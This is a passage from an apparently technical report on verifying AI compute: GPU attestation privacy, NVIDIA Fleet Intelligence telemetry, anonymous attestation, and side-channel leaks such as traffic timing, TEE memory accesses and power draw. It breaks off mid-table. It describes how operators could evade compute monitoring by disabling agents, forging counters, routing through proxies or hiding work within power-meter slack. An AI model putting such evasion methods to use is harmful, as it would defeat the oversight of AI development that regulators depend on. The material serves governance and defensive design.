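Suppose the company checks the eight GPUs in one of its servers on 1 March. Software on the server collects a signed report and a certificate chain from each GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*, it sends these to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) in a request that also contains the nonce and the GPU architecture. To check the evidence, NRAS also needs files from NVIDIA's reference-value service and responses from its certificate-status service.

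The company or the regulator can instead run the verifier on its own computer, which then contacts those other two services directly. A request for reference values includes the exact version, such as driver 535.104.05 for the GH100, the chip inside an H100, in the example from NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*. A certificate-status request contains an identifier for the certificate, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*.

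| Service | Contents of a request | What NVIDIA can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Nonce, evidence and certificates | Which GPUs the request covers, their firmware versions and whether they passed |
| Reference values | Name of a driver or firmware file | Which versions the verifier expects to find |
| Certificate status | Identifier of a certificate | Which GPU somebody is checking |

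NVIDIA also sees the sender's network address and the time of each request. An account key can identify the customer even if the address changes. NVIDIA announced that all three services would require such keys from 15 August 2025. In instructions updated in June 2026, Intel still describes the key as optional for NRAS but warns that NVIDIA may slow down requests without one.

According to the privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. NVIDIA uses them to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. It promises to delete them when it no longer needs them for these purposes, but sets no fixed period. NRAS runs inside an attested TEE, but that doesn't prevent NVIDIA from keeping these records.

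### How separate checks become a history

NVIDIA could build a history of each GPU by sorting its records by certificate. The table gives an invented example for one GPU.

| Date | Record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | First check, from an address in Dublin | The company has put the GPU into service |
| 1 March | New driver version, on this GPU and 1,200 others | The company is updating part of its fleet |
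| 10 to 24 May | No checks | Repair, storage or a long job that nobody wanted to interrupt |
| 2 June | Check from an address in Frankfurt | The company has moved the GPU |
| 9 September | Check under another customer's account | The company has sold the GPU or rented it out |

A competitor would pay for these records, even though none of them contains a weight or a prompt. If the company checked all 10,000 GPUs every day, NVIDIA would receive 3.65 million such records a year. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA compiles these histories, but its notice would allow it to do so for security purposes, such as tracing a stolen key.

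Relying parties can also link devices, because the signed token that NRAS returns includes a permanent identifier for each GPU. Two customers who rented from the same cloud provider in different weeks could compare their tokens to find out whether they had used the same GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* also lists an optional field for the connections between GPUs and switches, which could reveal the GPUs that share a server.

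One signed part of the token contains the overall result, the nonce and a hash of each GPU's details, while the details are in separate parts. The company could give the regulator only the overall part, which proves that every GPU in the request passed but doesn't disclose identifiers or firmware versions. However, if the company had the same eight GPUs attested twice with fresh nonces, the hashes would differ, and the regulator would think it had checked sixteen GPUs.

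### Intel's and AMD's certificates

Intel also issues a certificate unique to each server, but the data centre operator can fetch the certificates when it installs the machines, then supply them to verifiers from its own cache. To check for revocation, a verifier downloads Intel's complete list of revoked certificates instead of asking about one certificate. Intel therefore learns that the operator has these machines, but not when anyone checks them. The verifier can still recognise each machine by its certificate.

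An operator gives up that privacy if it uses Intel's cloud verifier, which receives every check. The service normally passes GPU evidence on to NRAS, so both Intel and NVIDIA receive the identifiers. NVIDIA presumably sees Intel's network address rather than the customer's, but if the customer supplies an NVIDIA key, Intel forwards that too. Intel now offers to check GPU evidence with a copy of NVIDIA's verifier that Intel runs. This avoids the call to NRAS, although the verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

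AMD processors can sign with either of two kinds of key:

- The *versioned chip endorsement key* belongs to one processor and changes with its firmware version. To download the certificate, the requester sends AMD the processor's identifier and the version numbers. The operator can cache the certificate until the next firmware update.
- The *versioned loaded endorsement key* belongs to a cloud provider, which loads it into its machines. Its certificate names the provider, and the provider can have the processor's identifier replaced with zeros in the report. A customer then learns that the machine is a genuine AMD processor at that provider, but not which one. Amazon's cloud uses keys of this kind.

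A cloud customer loses little when attestations are signed with the provider's shared key, because the customer only needs to know that its machine is genuine. A regulator, however, could no longer use the attestations to count machines. If the company in the running case had such a key, it could use one processor to produce attestations for all 1,250 servers. A leak would also be more serious than the leak of a single machine's key, since anyone with the shared key could impersonate any of the provider's machines, and revoking it would affect all of them.

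### From serial numbers to anonymous attestation

The dispute over permanent identifiers predates AI chips. In 1999, Intel gave the Pentium III a serial number that software could read. Privacy campaigners objected that websites could use it to track people, and Intel removed it from later processors.

The Trusted Computing Group faced the same problem with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip for personal computers. Giving every TPM the same private key would have made them indistinguishable, but a single stolen key would then have discredited them all. The group's first solution relied on a *privacy authority*:

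1. Each TPM leaves the factory with a permanent key pair.
2. The TPM creates a second key pair and sends the public key to the authority, together with proof that it holds the permanent key.
3. The authority checks that the TPM is genuine and certifies the new key without naming the TPM.
4. The TPM signs its reports with the new key, and can ask for another whenever it wants to look like a different device.

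Verifiers can't link the two keys, but the authority can. If it shares its records with a verifier, the TPM loses its anonymity. The authority also has to be online whenever a TPM needs a new key, and it has to be well protected because its records identify everyone.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation*, published in 2004 by Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen, describes a scheme that doesn't depend on an authority keeping its records secret. The TPM chooses a secret number *f* and obtains a credential for it once, without showing *f* to the issuer. When the TPM later signs, it proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid credential for the secret behind its signature. Even the issuer can't tell which TPM signed. Researchers later found flaws in the original scheme and in some of its successors, so a regulator should specify a current version rather than the 2004 one.

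A verifier can still recognise a returning device if both sides agree to it. Along with its signature, the device sends a pseudonym

*K* = H(*name*)^*f*

where *name* is a piece of text that the two sides have agreed on and the hash turns it into an element of a mathematical group. For example, take powers of whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose that chip A has the secret 3 and chip B has the secret 7.

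| Name | H(*name*) | Pseudonym of chip A | Pseudonym of chip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Customer | 9 | 16 | 4 |

Chip A's pseudonym for the regulator is 18 because 4³ = 64, which leaves 18 when divided by 23. It stays 18 whenever the regulator uses the same name, so the regulator can recognise the chip. A customer who uses a different name gets 16 and can't match it to the regulator's 18 without knowing the secret. In this small example anyone could find the secret by trying every value, but real systems use groups of around 2²⁵⁶ elements. If the verifier supplies a fresh random name each time, each pseudonym appears only once and nobody can link two signatures.

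This gives the regulator a way to count chips for claim (a) without tracking them. The regulator could set the name "firmware check, March 2027" for all companies. Each chip has one pseudonym for that name, so 9,800 different pseudonyms mean 9,800 different chips, as long as each chip has only one credential. In April, the regulator sets a new name and gets an unrelated set of pseudonyms. All companies have to use the same name in a given month, or one chip could be counted for two companies. Each company should also refuse any name it answered in an earlier month, because repeating it would let the regulator link the two rounds.

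### Why Intel abandoned anonymous attestation

Intel developed Direct Anonymous Attestation into *Enhanced Privacy ID* (EPID) and had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys by 2016. If a thief publishes a chip's secret key, any verifier can compute the pseudonym that the key would produce and reject it. EPID's main addition was a way to revoke a key that nobody has recovered. If the verifier has only a suspicious signature, every chip must prove that it did not create that signature. A revocation list of 1,000 signatures therefore adds 1,000 proofs to every attestation.

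From 2015, Intel used EPID for SGX, its first TEE for general software. Services could choose between linkable and unlinkable signatures, but they had to register with Intel and send each report to Intel's online service for checking. Intel therefore saw which service was asking and when, although the cryptography hid which processor had signed the report.

In 2018, Intel began to offer the certificates described above, which let data centres run their own verifiers and check machines without Intel observing. The certificates also let verifiers recognise individual machines, but a data centre usually knows which machines it owns, so anonymity probably mattered less to it than independence from Intel's servers. Intel closed the EPID service for SGX in April 2025.

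Anonymity had also made stolen keys more dangerous. In 2018, the researchers who discovered the Foreshadow attack extracted an attestation key from an SGX processor. They pointed out that because signatures did not identify the processor that made them, one compromised machine could undermine trust in every SGX machine. A thief with one anonymous key can pretend to be thousands of different devices, which an ordinary key would prevent because the thief would have to present the same certificate each time.

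### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA's newest service, Fleet Intelligence, does not try to keep machines anonymous, because its purpose is to tell operators about each one. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 as optional software for monitoring GPUs and made it generally available in 2026 at no charge. The operator installs a small monitoring program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service, where the operator can view it on a dashboard.

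According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent sends each GPU's serial number, a second unique identifier, and the driver and firmware versions. For the server, it sends the hostname, the time of the last restart, the public and private network addresses, an identifier that survives restarts, the hardware addresses of the network cards, and the serial numbers of the disks. Hiding the GPU certificates alone would therefore not make a server anonymous. If a technician moved the GPUs to another server, their serial numbers would link the two machines.

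The agent also sends *telemetry*, such as temperature, power draw and how busy each kind of arithmetic unit is, which can reveal something about the workload. By default, it sends this every minute and updates its inventory every hour, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. At one batch a minute, the company's 1,250 servers would send 1.8 million batches a day. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change.

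The agent collects signed measurements from each GPU once a day, or whenever the operator asks, and sends them to NRAS. NVIDIA says that NRAS returns a pass or fail result to the Fleet Intelligence service. The operator can shorten the interval to five minutes or turn the checks off.

These checks support only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Fleet Intelligence monitors older Hopper GPUs, including the H100 and H200, but does not attest them. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* adds that the checks apply only to GPUs that are not in confidential-computing mode. If the company in the running case used H100s, or ran newer GPUs in confidential-computing mode, the regulator would need a separate attestation system for claim (a).

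### Where Fleet Intelligence gets a GPU's location

Operators assign their machines to *compute zones*, which can represent data centres, states or countries. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the zone is an optional label that the operator can also set, overwrite or clear from the command line. The zone is therefore the operator's declaration, not a measurement by the chip.

The server's public network address gives an independent clue to its location, but it is easy to disguise because the agent can send its data through a proxy, a computer that forwards traffic. Many data centres use proxies for ordinary security reasons, but a smuggler in Shenzhen could use one in Singapore to make the traffic appear to come from there. A delay check would be harder to fool this way.

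The published documentation doesn't describe the delay-based feature that TRT World reported in December 2025. The list of collected data has no field for signal delay or coordinates, and the user guide explains only the zones. NVIDIA could still time the exchanges at its own servers without adding a field to the agent's data, so the documentation doesn't show whether the feature is in use.

Anyone who relies on Fleet Intelligence for claim (b) should therefore ask NVIDIA which of these sources it uses. A zone that the operator typed in is an inventory record, the kind of evidence that the CSET study found insufficiently secure. The dashboard's inventory reports also download as CSV files, which are plain text, so an operator could edit one before passing it to an auditor. An auditor would do better to get the data directly from NVIDIA, along with the signed results from NRAS.

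### The November 2026 requirement

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA wants them to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The announcement did not include a start date. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

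The announcement came shortly after the bureau issued new rules on remote access to chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. An executive at a server seller with a base in Malaysia told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval. He also worried that honest customers who had already passed background checks would face another compliance requirement.

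Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate Tavenner cites. The Fleet Intelligence count also includes any enrolled Hopper GPUs, which the service can't attest.

The requirement leaves out American neoclouds, the largest American cloud companies, and firms that buy chips for their own use. A smuggler's front company could avoid it by claiming to be one of these. Covered operators still control the agent, so they can stop it, disable its attestation checks, or use a single command to delete its credentials and end all reporting. NVIDIA therefore needs a rule for servers that stop reporting.

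The purpose of the service has changed for customers within a year. Operators who installed an optional maintenance tool agreed to share temperatures and error counts to keep their machines running. Some of them now have to use the same tool to provide evidence for American export controls. NVIDIA could reduce the loss of privacy by letting a neocloud enrol for identity and location checks without sending telemetry. The agent already has settings for turning off metrics, so this would require a change of policy more than new software.

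### Beijing's questions about backdoors

China is concerned that location features could give the United States access to secure systems, TRT World reported. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with American export limits.

When it introduced the monitoring service, NVIDIA stated that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It has also argued that a secret control would be a vulnerability that attackers could exploit.

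The published evidence supports part of this denial. NVIDIA (2026) released the Fleet Intelligence agent under an open-source licence, so a buyer can read the code, compile it and examine the data before it leaves the server. A buyer can also check NVIDIA's description of the agent as read-only, meaning that it can't change the server's settings. But buyers can't inspect most of the GPU's firmware or NVIDIA's cloud service in the same way, so the open-source agent is weak evidence that the hardware has no backdoor. Chinese officials have not published evidence that the hardware has one.

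NVIDIA's denial also covers only tracking technology in the hardware, whereas Fleet Intelligence tracks GPUs with software that the operator installs. Certificates still give NVIDIA some influence over chips it has already sold. If it revoked a GPU's certificate, the GPU would keep computing, but customers who insist on attestation would refuse to send it confidential work. This falls well short of a kill switch, though an operating licence like the one Representative Foster plans would come much closer.

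### Counting chips without tracking them

Regulators want linkability and customers want to avoid it, both for good reasons. The regulator can resolve much of this conflict by specifying which answers it needs to link.

To count chips, the regulator has to know whether two attestations in the same monthly round came from the same chip, but it doesn't have to link a chip's attestations from one month to the next. To exclude a stolen key, it has to recognise only that key. Anonymous attestation with a new pseudonym for each chip every month meets both needs. It also limits the damage from an undetected theft, because a stolen key would produce only one pseudonym a month.

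Finding diverted chips requires much more linking. When a chip stops responding, investigators need to know which chip it is, who bought it and where it last responded. Anonymous attestation would remove this information. A regulator could separate the two claims by collecting anonymous responses for claim (a) and identified responses for claim (b). It would have to collect them at different times and over different connections, because otherwise it could match them by network address.

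### Ways to limit what the vendor learns

The table compares four remedies for the running case. They can work together.

| Remedy | What NVIDIA still learns | Can the regulator count chips? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local verification | Which certificates and versions somebody is checking | Yes | The regulator receives every permanent identifier |
| Cached answers | The same, but only when the cache needs updating | Yes | Revocations take effect late |
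| Anonymous group signatures | Nothing about individual chips from the signatures | Yes, with a shared name each month | GPUs would need new credentials |
| Neutral verifier | Only what the verifier asks for | It receives a count | The neutral body can link everything |

NVIDIA's attestation software already supports **local verification**. It lets users check the evidence on their own computer or send it to a remote service. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the remote service as the most secure option. That ranking makes sense for a customer who might misconfigure a local verifier, but it doesn't account for what NVIDIA learns. The regulator has to run the local verifier itself, since it would otherwise have to take the company's word for the result.

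Local verification hides the evidence and the result from NVIDIA, but each status request still identifies a GPU. The software can make these requests less often by caching the answers for a set time, according to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*. If the regulator checked 10,000 GPUs every day and kept each answer for a week, it would send 10,000 status requests a week instead of 70,000. But a stolen key could then remain usable for up to a week after NVIDIA revoked it.

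NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, which caches certificate status and reference values. If many companies shared one cache, NVIDIA would have trouble telling which company had asked about which GPU. NVIDIA's service publishes an index of its reference value files, as an IETF wiki page shows, so a verifier could download all of them without disclosing which one it needed. NVIDIA could make certificate status checks equally private by publishing a complete list of revoked certificates, as Intel does.

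**Group signatures**, the family of techniques that includes EPID, would give the strongest protection against linking by both NVIDIA and the regulator. But to use them, NVIDIA would have to issue anonymous credentials, change the firmware and possibly the hardware, and accept the problem with stolen keys that Foreshadow exposed. The signatures would not hide network addresses, so the company would still have to route its answers through a relay to stop NVIDIA or anyone else from linking them by address.

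A **neutral verifier** could achieve most of the same result with today's GPUs. It would collect the reports, check them against cached data, remove duplicates and send the regulator one signed statement, such as "9,800 different GPUs passed". NVIDIA would not see the results, and the regulator would not see the certificates. The verifier would play the same role as the TPM's privacy authority and have the same weakness, because it could keep a copy of everything.

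To reduce that risk, the neutral body could run the verifier in a TEE at a site that neither the company nor the regulator controls, using a reproducible build that both have reviewed. The program could hash each certificate together with a secret key, count the distinct hashes, and discard the key at the end of the month. Without the key, nobody could match March's hashes to April's, even with a full list of NVIDIA's certificates. The program would need to keep the certificates and the key inside the TEE. The regulator would also have to decide before the first round whether a failed check should reveal which GPU had failed.

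## What the metadata gives away

A neutral verifier can remove device identifiers before the regulator sees a result, but each kind of evidence in the running case also discloses something about the company's software, models or operations. Network traffic, memory accesses and power draw reveal more while the workload runs, even when encryption protects it.

### Versions in a hardware report

The signed report for claim (a) gives each chip's exact firmware version. If list F contains three versions and a researcher announces a flaw in the oldest, anyone who holds the reports from 1 March can pick out the servers that had the flawed version that day. A thief who stole the reports from the regulator could use them to choose which servers to attack.

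The company can't fix this by deleting the version field, because the signature covers that field and the report would become invalid. Even without the field, a verifier could work out the version by comparing the report's 64 measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each release.

The verifier therefore has to give a less precise answer. It can read the exact version and tell the regulator only that the chip meets the minimum. The drawback is that when someone finds a new flaw, the regulator can't tell at once which servers need an update, as it could with exact versions. It has to raise the minimum and order another round of checks, but this is little extra work because a round takes about 1,250 requests.

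### Hashes and salted commitments

Claim (c) identifies a model by the plain hash of its weights, *h*, which anyone can use to test a guess. Suppose the company sells a public model under its own brand and wants to keep that secret. A competitor can download popular public models, hash each one and look for a match. Chantasantitam and colleagues took about 27 seconds to hash 15 GB, and at that speed one machine could hash about 3,200 models of that size in a day. Sites that host public models often list the hashes of their files, so the competitor might only have to look them up.

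A single hash of all the weights doesn't reveal which public model a company fine-tuned, because any change to the weights produces a new hash. But if the company publishes a separate hash for each layer and has retrained only the last few layers, the hashes of the others will still match those of the public original.

A *salted commitment* prevents this kind of guessing. It is the hash commitment introduced earlier, *c* = H(*M* ‖ *r*), where *M* stands for the weights and the secret random number *r* is called the salt. In the attested test, it replaces *h*:

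1. The company chooses a 256-bit salt and publishes *c* before the test.
2. It encrypts *M* and *r* and uploads both to the TEE.
3. The TEE recomputes *c*, checks that it matches, runs the test and signs the statement that the model committed to in *c* scored below 20.
4. The TEE that serves customers also receives *M* and *r* and repeats the check before it accepts prompts.

The regulator can follow one model from the test to deployment without learning which model it is. A competitor who guesses *M* correctly can't confirm the guess, because it would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts. If a court later needs to know which model it is, the company can reveal the salt *r*.

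The salt adds 32 bytes of storage and almost no computing time. But it protects nothing if the company uses a predictable value, such as the date, or publishes the unsalted hash elsewhere. The company should also salt its commitments to settings with few plausible values, such as the batch size.

The test record can also disclose the prompts and tools used in the test, which are in File S. The company may regard its system prompt as a trade secret. The size of the encrypted upload also shows roughly how large the model is. A 15 GB upload at 16 bits per parameter means about 7.5 billion parameters. To obscure this, the company could pad the upload with random data to a standard size.

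### The architecture in a zero-knowledge proof

A verifier can't check a proof without knowing which equations the proof is about. In the usual design, these equations fix the number of layers, the width of each layer and the functions between them, so the company publishes its model's architecture along with the proof.

The architecture reveals the model's size. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has about 12*Ld*² parameters, where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is their width. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, which gives 174 billion parameters, close to OpenAI's published figure of 175 billion. Someone who also knows the training compute can estimate the amount of data, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model of that size with 10²⁵ operations would use about 9.5 trillion tokens.

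The proof's size can also reveal the text's length. Solberg's proofs more than doubled in size when the text was four times as long.

A *universal circuit* hides the architecture by using one set of equations for a whole family of models and making the details of the particular model part of the secret witness. The simplest version sets a maximum size and pads smaller models with zeros. Suppose the maximum is 128 layers of width 16,384 and the company's model has 64 layers of width 8,192. The matrix calculations grow by a factor of 2 × 2² = 8. FlashProve uses about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, so hiding the architecture this way would raise that to nearly 600 times.

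The company could reduce the extra work by choosing from a few standard sizes, which would disclose only the model's size class. A TEE hides the architecture with less extra work. Allen and colleagues note that a TEE can conceal any part of a computation, including the program, so the company can upload the architecture in the same encrypted file as the weights.

### What a replay hands over

A replay exposes the weights much more than the data, because replaying each segment requires a complete checkpoint. A checkpoint from near the end of training is almost the finished model, and the regulator should always replay the last segment.

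Replaying 300 of 10,000 segments exposes about 3% of the data, which can reveal the makeup of the rest. For example, a random sample of 10,000 documents would show the share of computer code in the training data to within about one percentage point. The replay also requires the company's training code and settings, which a competitor could use in its own models.

A trusted cluster would hide all of this from the regulator, but the chips alone for the 1,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would cost about $30 million, at $30,000 per H100.

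### What a location reply can add

A reply to a location check reveals the chip's approximate position, and it may also show how busy the chip is. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, sent GPUs small computing tasks and studied how other work on the GPU changed the response times. They found that the delays could reveal meaningful patterns of use, though they present the delays as rough indicators.

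If a location check uses the GPU's main processors to compute the answer, the response delay could also reveal how heavily the GPU is being used. The delay should reveal less if a separate security processor on the chip answers instead. The verifier can also withhold the exact delay and report only whether the chip was within the permitted distance.

### Sizes and timing of encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually send their answers a few words or word fragments at a time. Encryption hides the text, but each encrypted message is longer than the original by a constant amount. An internet provider can therefore record the sizes of the messages and the time between them.

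In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this record discloses. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial language models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from message sizes and timing, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

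The researchers projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, an observer could find between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is less certain than it sounds. The published figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. At a detection rate of 20%, a single false alarm among them would have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to less than 5%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution but expect an attacker with more data to do better.

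They tried three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable and hard to protect. The scores below measure how well a classifier separated the two kinds of conversation, with 100% meaning perfect separation.

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data with each message |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in bursts |
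| Insert dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in batches worked much better on most of the other models they tried. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the current attack impractical.

The same leak could occur through the regulator's own equipment. The device proposed for claim (d), which records hashes of the data centre's traffic, would have access to everything the classifiers need, so the regulator could learn what customers were discussing without decrypting the traffic.

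The company could prevent this by padding answers before they reach the device. If it sent each answer in one piece and rounded its size up to a power of two, answers between 1 kB and 1 MB would come in only 11 sizes. The traffic would at most double, but customers would have to wait for the whole answer. An attested test can avoid the leak more easily. Nobody needs to watch the answers appear, so the TEE can send one message of fixed length at a fixed time.

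### Memory accesses inside a TEE

A TEE encrypts the contents of its memory, but the host computer can sometimes tell which parts of the memory a program is using. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting the software that splits text into tokens, describes an attack called TDXRay that used this information to recover users' prompts from an unmodified virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

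Visible memory accesses are a serious problem for a test with secret questions. If the test runs in the company's building, the company controls the host and might reconstruct the questions from the memory accesses. It could then train its next model on the answers. This attack doesn't require opening a chip or attaching a device to the wiring, so it is within reach of the adversary assumed in the rewritten claims.

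*OTRO* proposes *oblivious memory*, which makes extra reads and moves data around so that the pattern of accesses no longer depends on the text. In the classic square-root design, each read from a table of *n* entries also searches a buffer of about √*n* entries. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each read searches about 360 extra entries. Splitting text into tokens takes very little of the time needed to run a large model, so the slowdown may be tolerable. The owner of the questions could also split them into tokens before uploading them.

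Gu and colleagues found similar clues in the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. To remove them, they recommend encrypting the command headers and making every command take the same time. The second measure would slow every command to the speed of the slowest. They also suggest adding random delays, which would slow the system less but would only obscure the pattern, not remove it.

Newer chips don't remove the problem. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the generation after the H100 also encrypts the GPU's own memory, but this hides only the contents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists leakage during text generation as an open problem for TEEs. Few people have looked for such leaks, so the small number of published attacks is weak evidence of safety.

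### Power draw and the type of work

A regulator might deliberately measure power to check claim (d). For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

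The current may reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the architecture and even the weights of neural networks from physical emissions. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack that extracted weights from image-processing networks by measuring radio emissions from NVIDIA GPUs. None of these sources reports recovering a large language model spread over thousands of chips, but a company would still have good reason to object to a probe that stored raw recordings.

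The probe could record much less. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, but their accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one sample in 256. A sealed sensor could discard the rest, classify the work itself and send the regulator only the label. The regulator would then have to trust the sensor's classifier and couldn't reclassify old recordings when a better one became available.

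Reducing the detail also makes cheating easier. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine ordinary readings, such as power, temperature and utilisation, taken once a second. Across 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, they distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected one disguise only 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule that used the finer detail raised this to at least 98%. The two studies tested different workloads, but together they suggest that a regulator who expects disguises will ask for more revealing data.

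*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't need examples of cheating. It was trained on an H200's current during permitted work and flags anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

For 10,000 chips, that rate would mean about 27,000 false alarms a day. A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain, but even 270 a day would be a burden. The company would have to explain each alarm, perhaps by showing the regulator what the chip was doing, so a monitor that reveals little by itself could lead to much larger disclosures. The regulator also has to supervise the original recordings, because Kimpson found that training mixed into them could blind the detector without causing any alarms.

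### Power draw and the amount of work

Power is much less informative about how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power *P* as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation and *P*₀ is the power used for everything else. The meter shows only *P*. A company can reduce *r*, for example by calculating with shorter numbers, and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

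The researchers measured the range of these quantities on A100 GPUs and calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss, as a fraction of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work. In the worst case, the fraction was 1.16, which exceeds 1 because hidden work in a faster number format can outpace the declared work. The worst case assumes everything favours the cheater at once, but they also found a schedule of work that hid at least 0.41. With the tightest extra conditions, the fraction fell to 0.059.

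These figures affect the allowance X in claim (d), which assumed that power readings could account for the work to within 5% of capacity. At the rate used there, the 9,800 chips that answered could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a quarter. If the A100 figures carried over to these chips, the fraction of 0.41 would leave room for 1.2 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, more than the EU's threshold. The fraction of 0.059 would leave room for about 1.8 × 10²⁴, close to what claim (d) assumed.

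A meter alone protects the company's secrets well but gives the regulator only a loose limit on computation. Getting the lower figure also requires, among other conditions, repeating the declared work at a known operating point of the chip, which means having access to the work the company wanted to hide. A trusted cluster could repeat the work without showing it to the regulator.

### Telemetry sent to the vendor

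Fleet Intelligence collects several of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, along with data on the links between GPUs. NVIDIA says it will also gather anonymous fault data from all its customers to develop models that predict failures. The service gives customers earlier warnings of broken hardware, but it also gives NVIDIA a detailed view of how the machines work together.

When thousands of GPUs train one model, they exchange data at every step, so their links become busy at the same time. From this pattern, NVIDIA could infer when a large run started, how many GPUs took part and when it ended. For example, 10,000 H100s running together for 29 days would suggest a run of about 10²⁵ operations, months before the developer announced a model. By default, each server would send one batch of data a minute, which is much coarser than the readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment but still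 adds up to more than 40,000 batches in 29 days.

Monfared and colleagues point out that whoever controls the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Unless the hardware protects the readings, a dishonest company can hide its real activity by sending false figures, so telemetry reveals more about honest companies.

The company could hide the start and end of a run by keeping idle chips busy with dummy work. If its chips are idle 30% of the time and dummy work adds 600 watts to each idle chip, the extra power would average 1.8 megawatts. Dummy work would also hide real training from the regulator's power monitor, so a scheme that relies on power for claim (d) would have to forbid it. The company would do better to restrict who gets the detailed readings, for example by sending NVIDIA only daily averages, but NVIDIA would then miss faults that last only minutes.

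### Withholding the metadata in the running case

| Datum | Who sees it | What they can infer | How to withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact firmware versions | The verifier | Which machines have unfixed flaws | Report only that each chip meets the minimum |
| Plain hash of the weights | Anyone who reads the log | Whether the model is a public one | Publish a salted commitment |
| Layers and widths in a proof | Anyone who checks the proof | The model's size | Use a universal circuit, or test in a TEE |
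| Checkpoints and data for a replay | Whoever controls the replay machine | Nearly finished weights and the mix of training data | Use a trusted cluster that releases only a verdict |
| Delay of a location reply | The regulator's servers | Approximate position, perhaps how busy the chip is | Report only whether the chip is within range |
| Sizes and timing of answers | Internet providers and the regulator's network device | Topics of customers' conversations | Send padded answers in one piece |
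| Memory accesses during a test | The company, if it owns the host | The secret test questions | Test at a neutral site, or use oblivious memory |
| Current in the power cable | Whoever owns the probe | Type of work, perhaps the model's architecture | Classify inside a sealed sensor and discard the recording |
| Utilisation and link activity | NVIDIA, through Fleet Intelligence | Start, size and end of a training run | Turn off these metrics or send daily averages |

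## Whether verifiers learn more than designers intend

The leaks described so far come from a single attestation or from a running machine. A verifier can also combine many answers to learn something that no single answer reveals. No encryption or proof system prevents this, because the verifier receives each answer legitimately.

### Seven yes/no questions

Suppose the regulator may ask the company only one kind of question about a training run: did it take fewer than *T* operations? The company proves each answer in zero knowledge, but the regulator chooses *T*. It starts with a range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ and each time picks the *T* that halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. If the run took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the answers are:

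| Question | *T* | Below *T*? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 10²⁴ to 3.16 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 5.62 × 10²⁴ | No | 5.62 × 10²⁴ to 3.16 × 10²⁵ |
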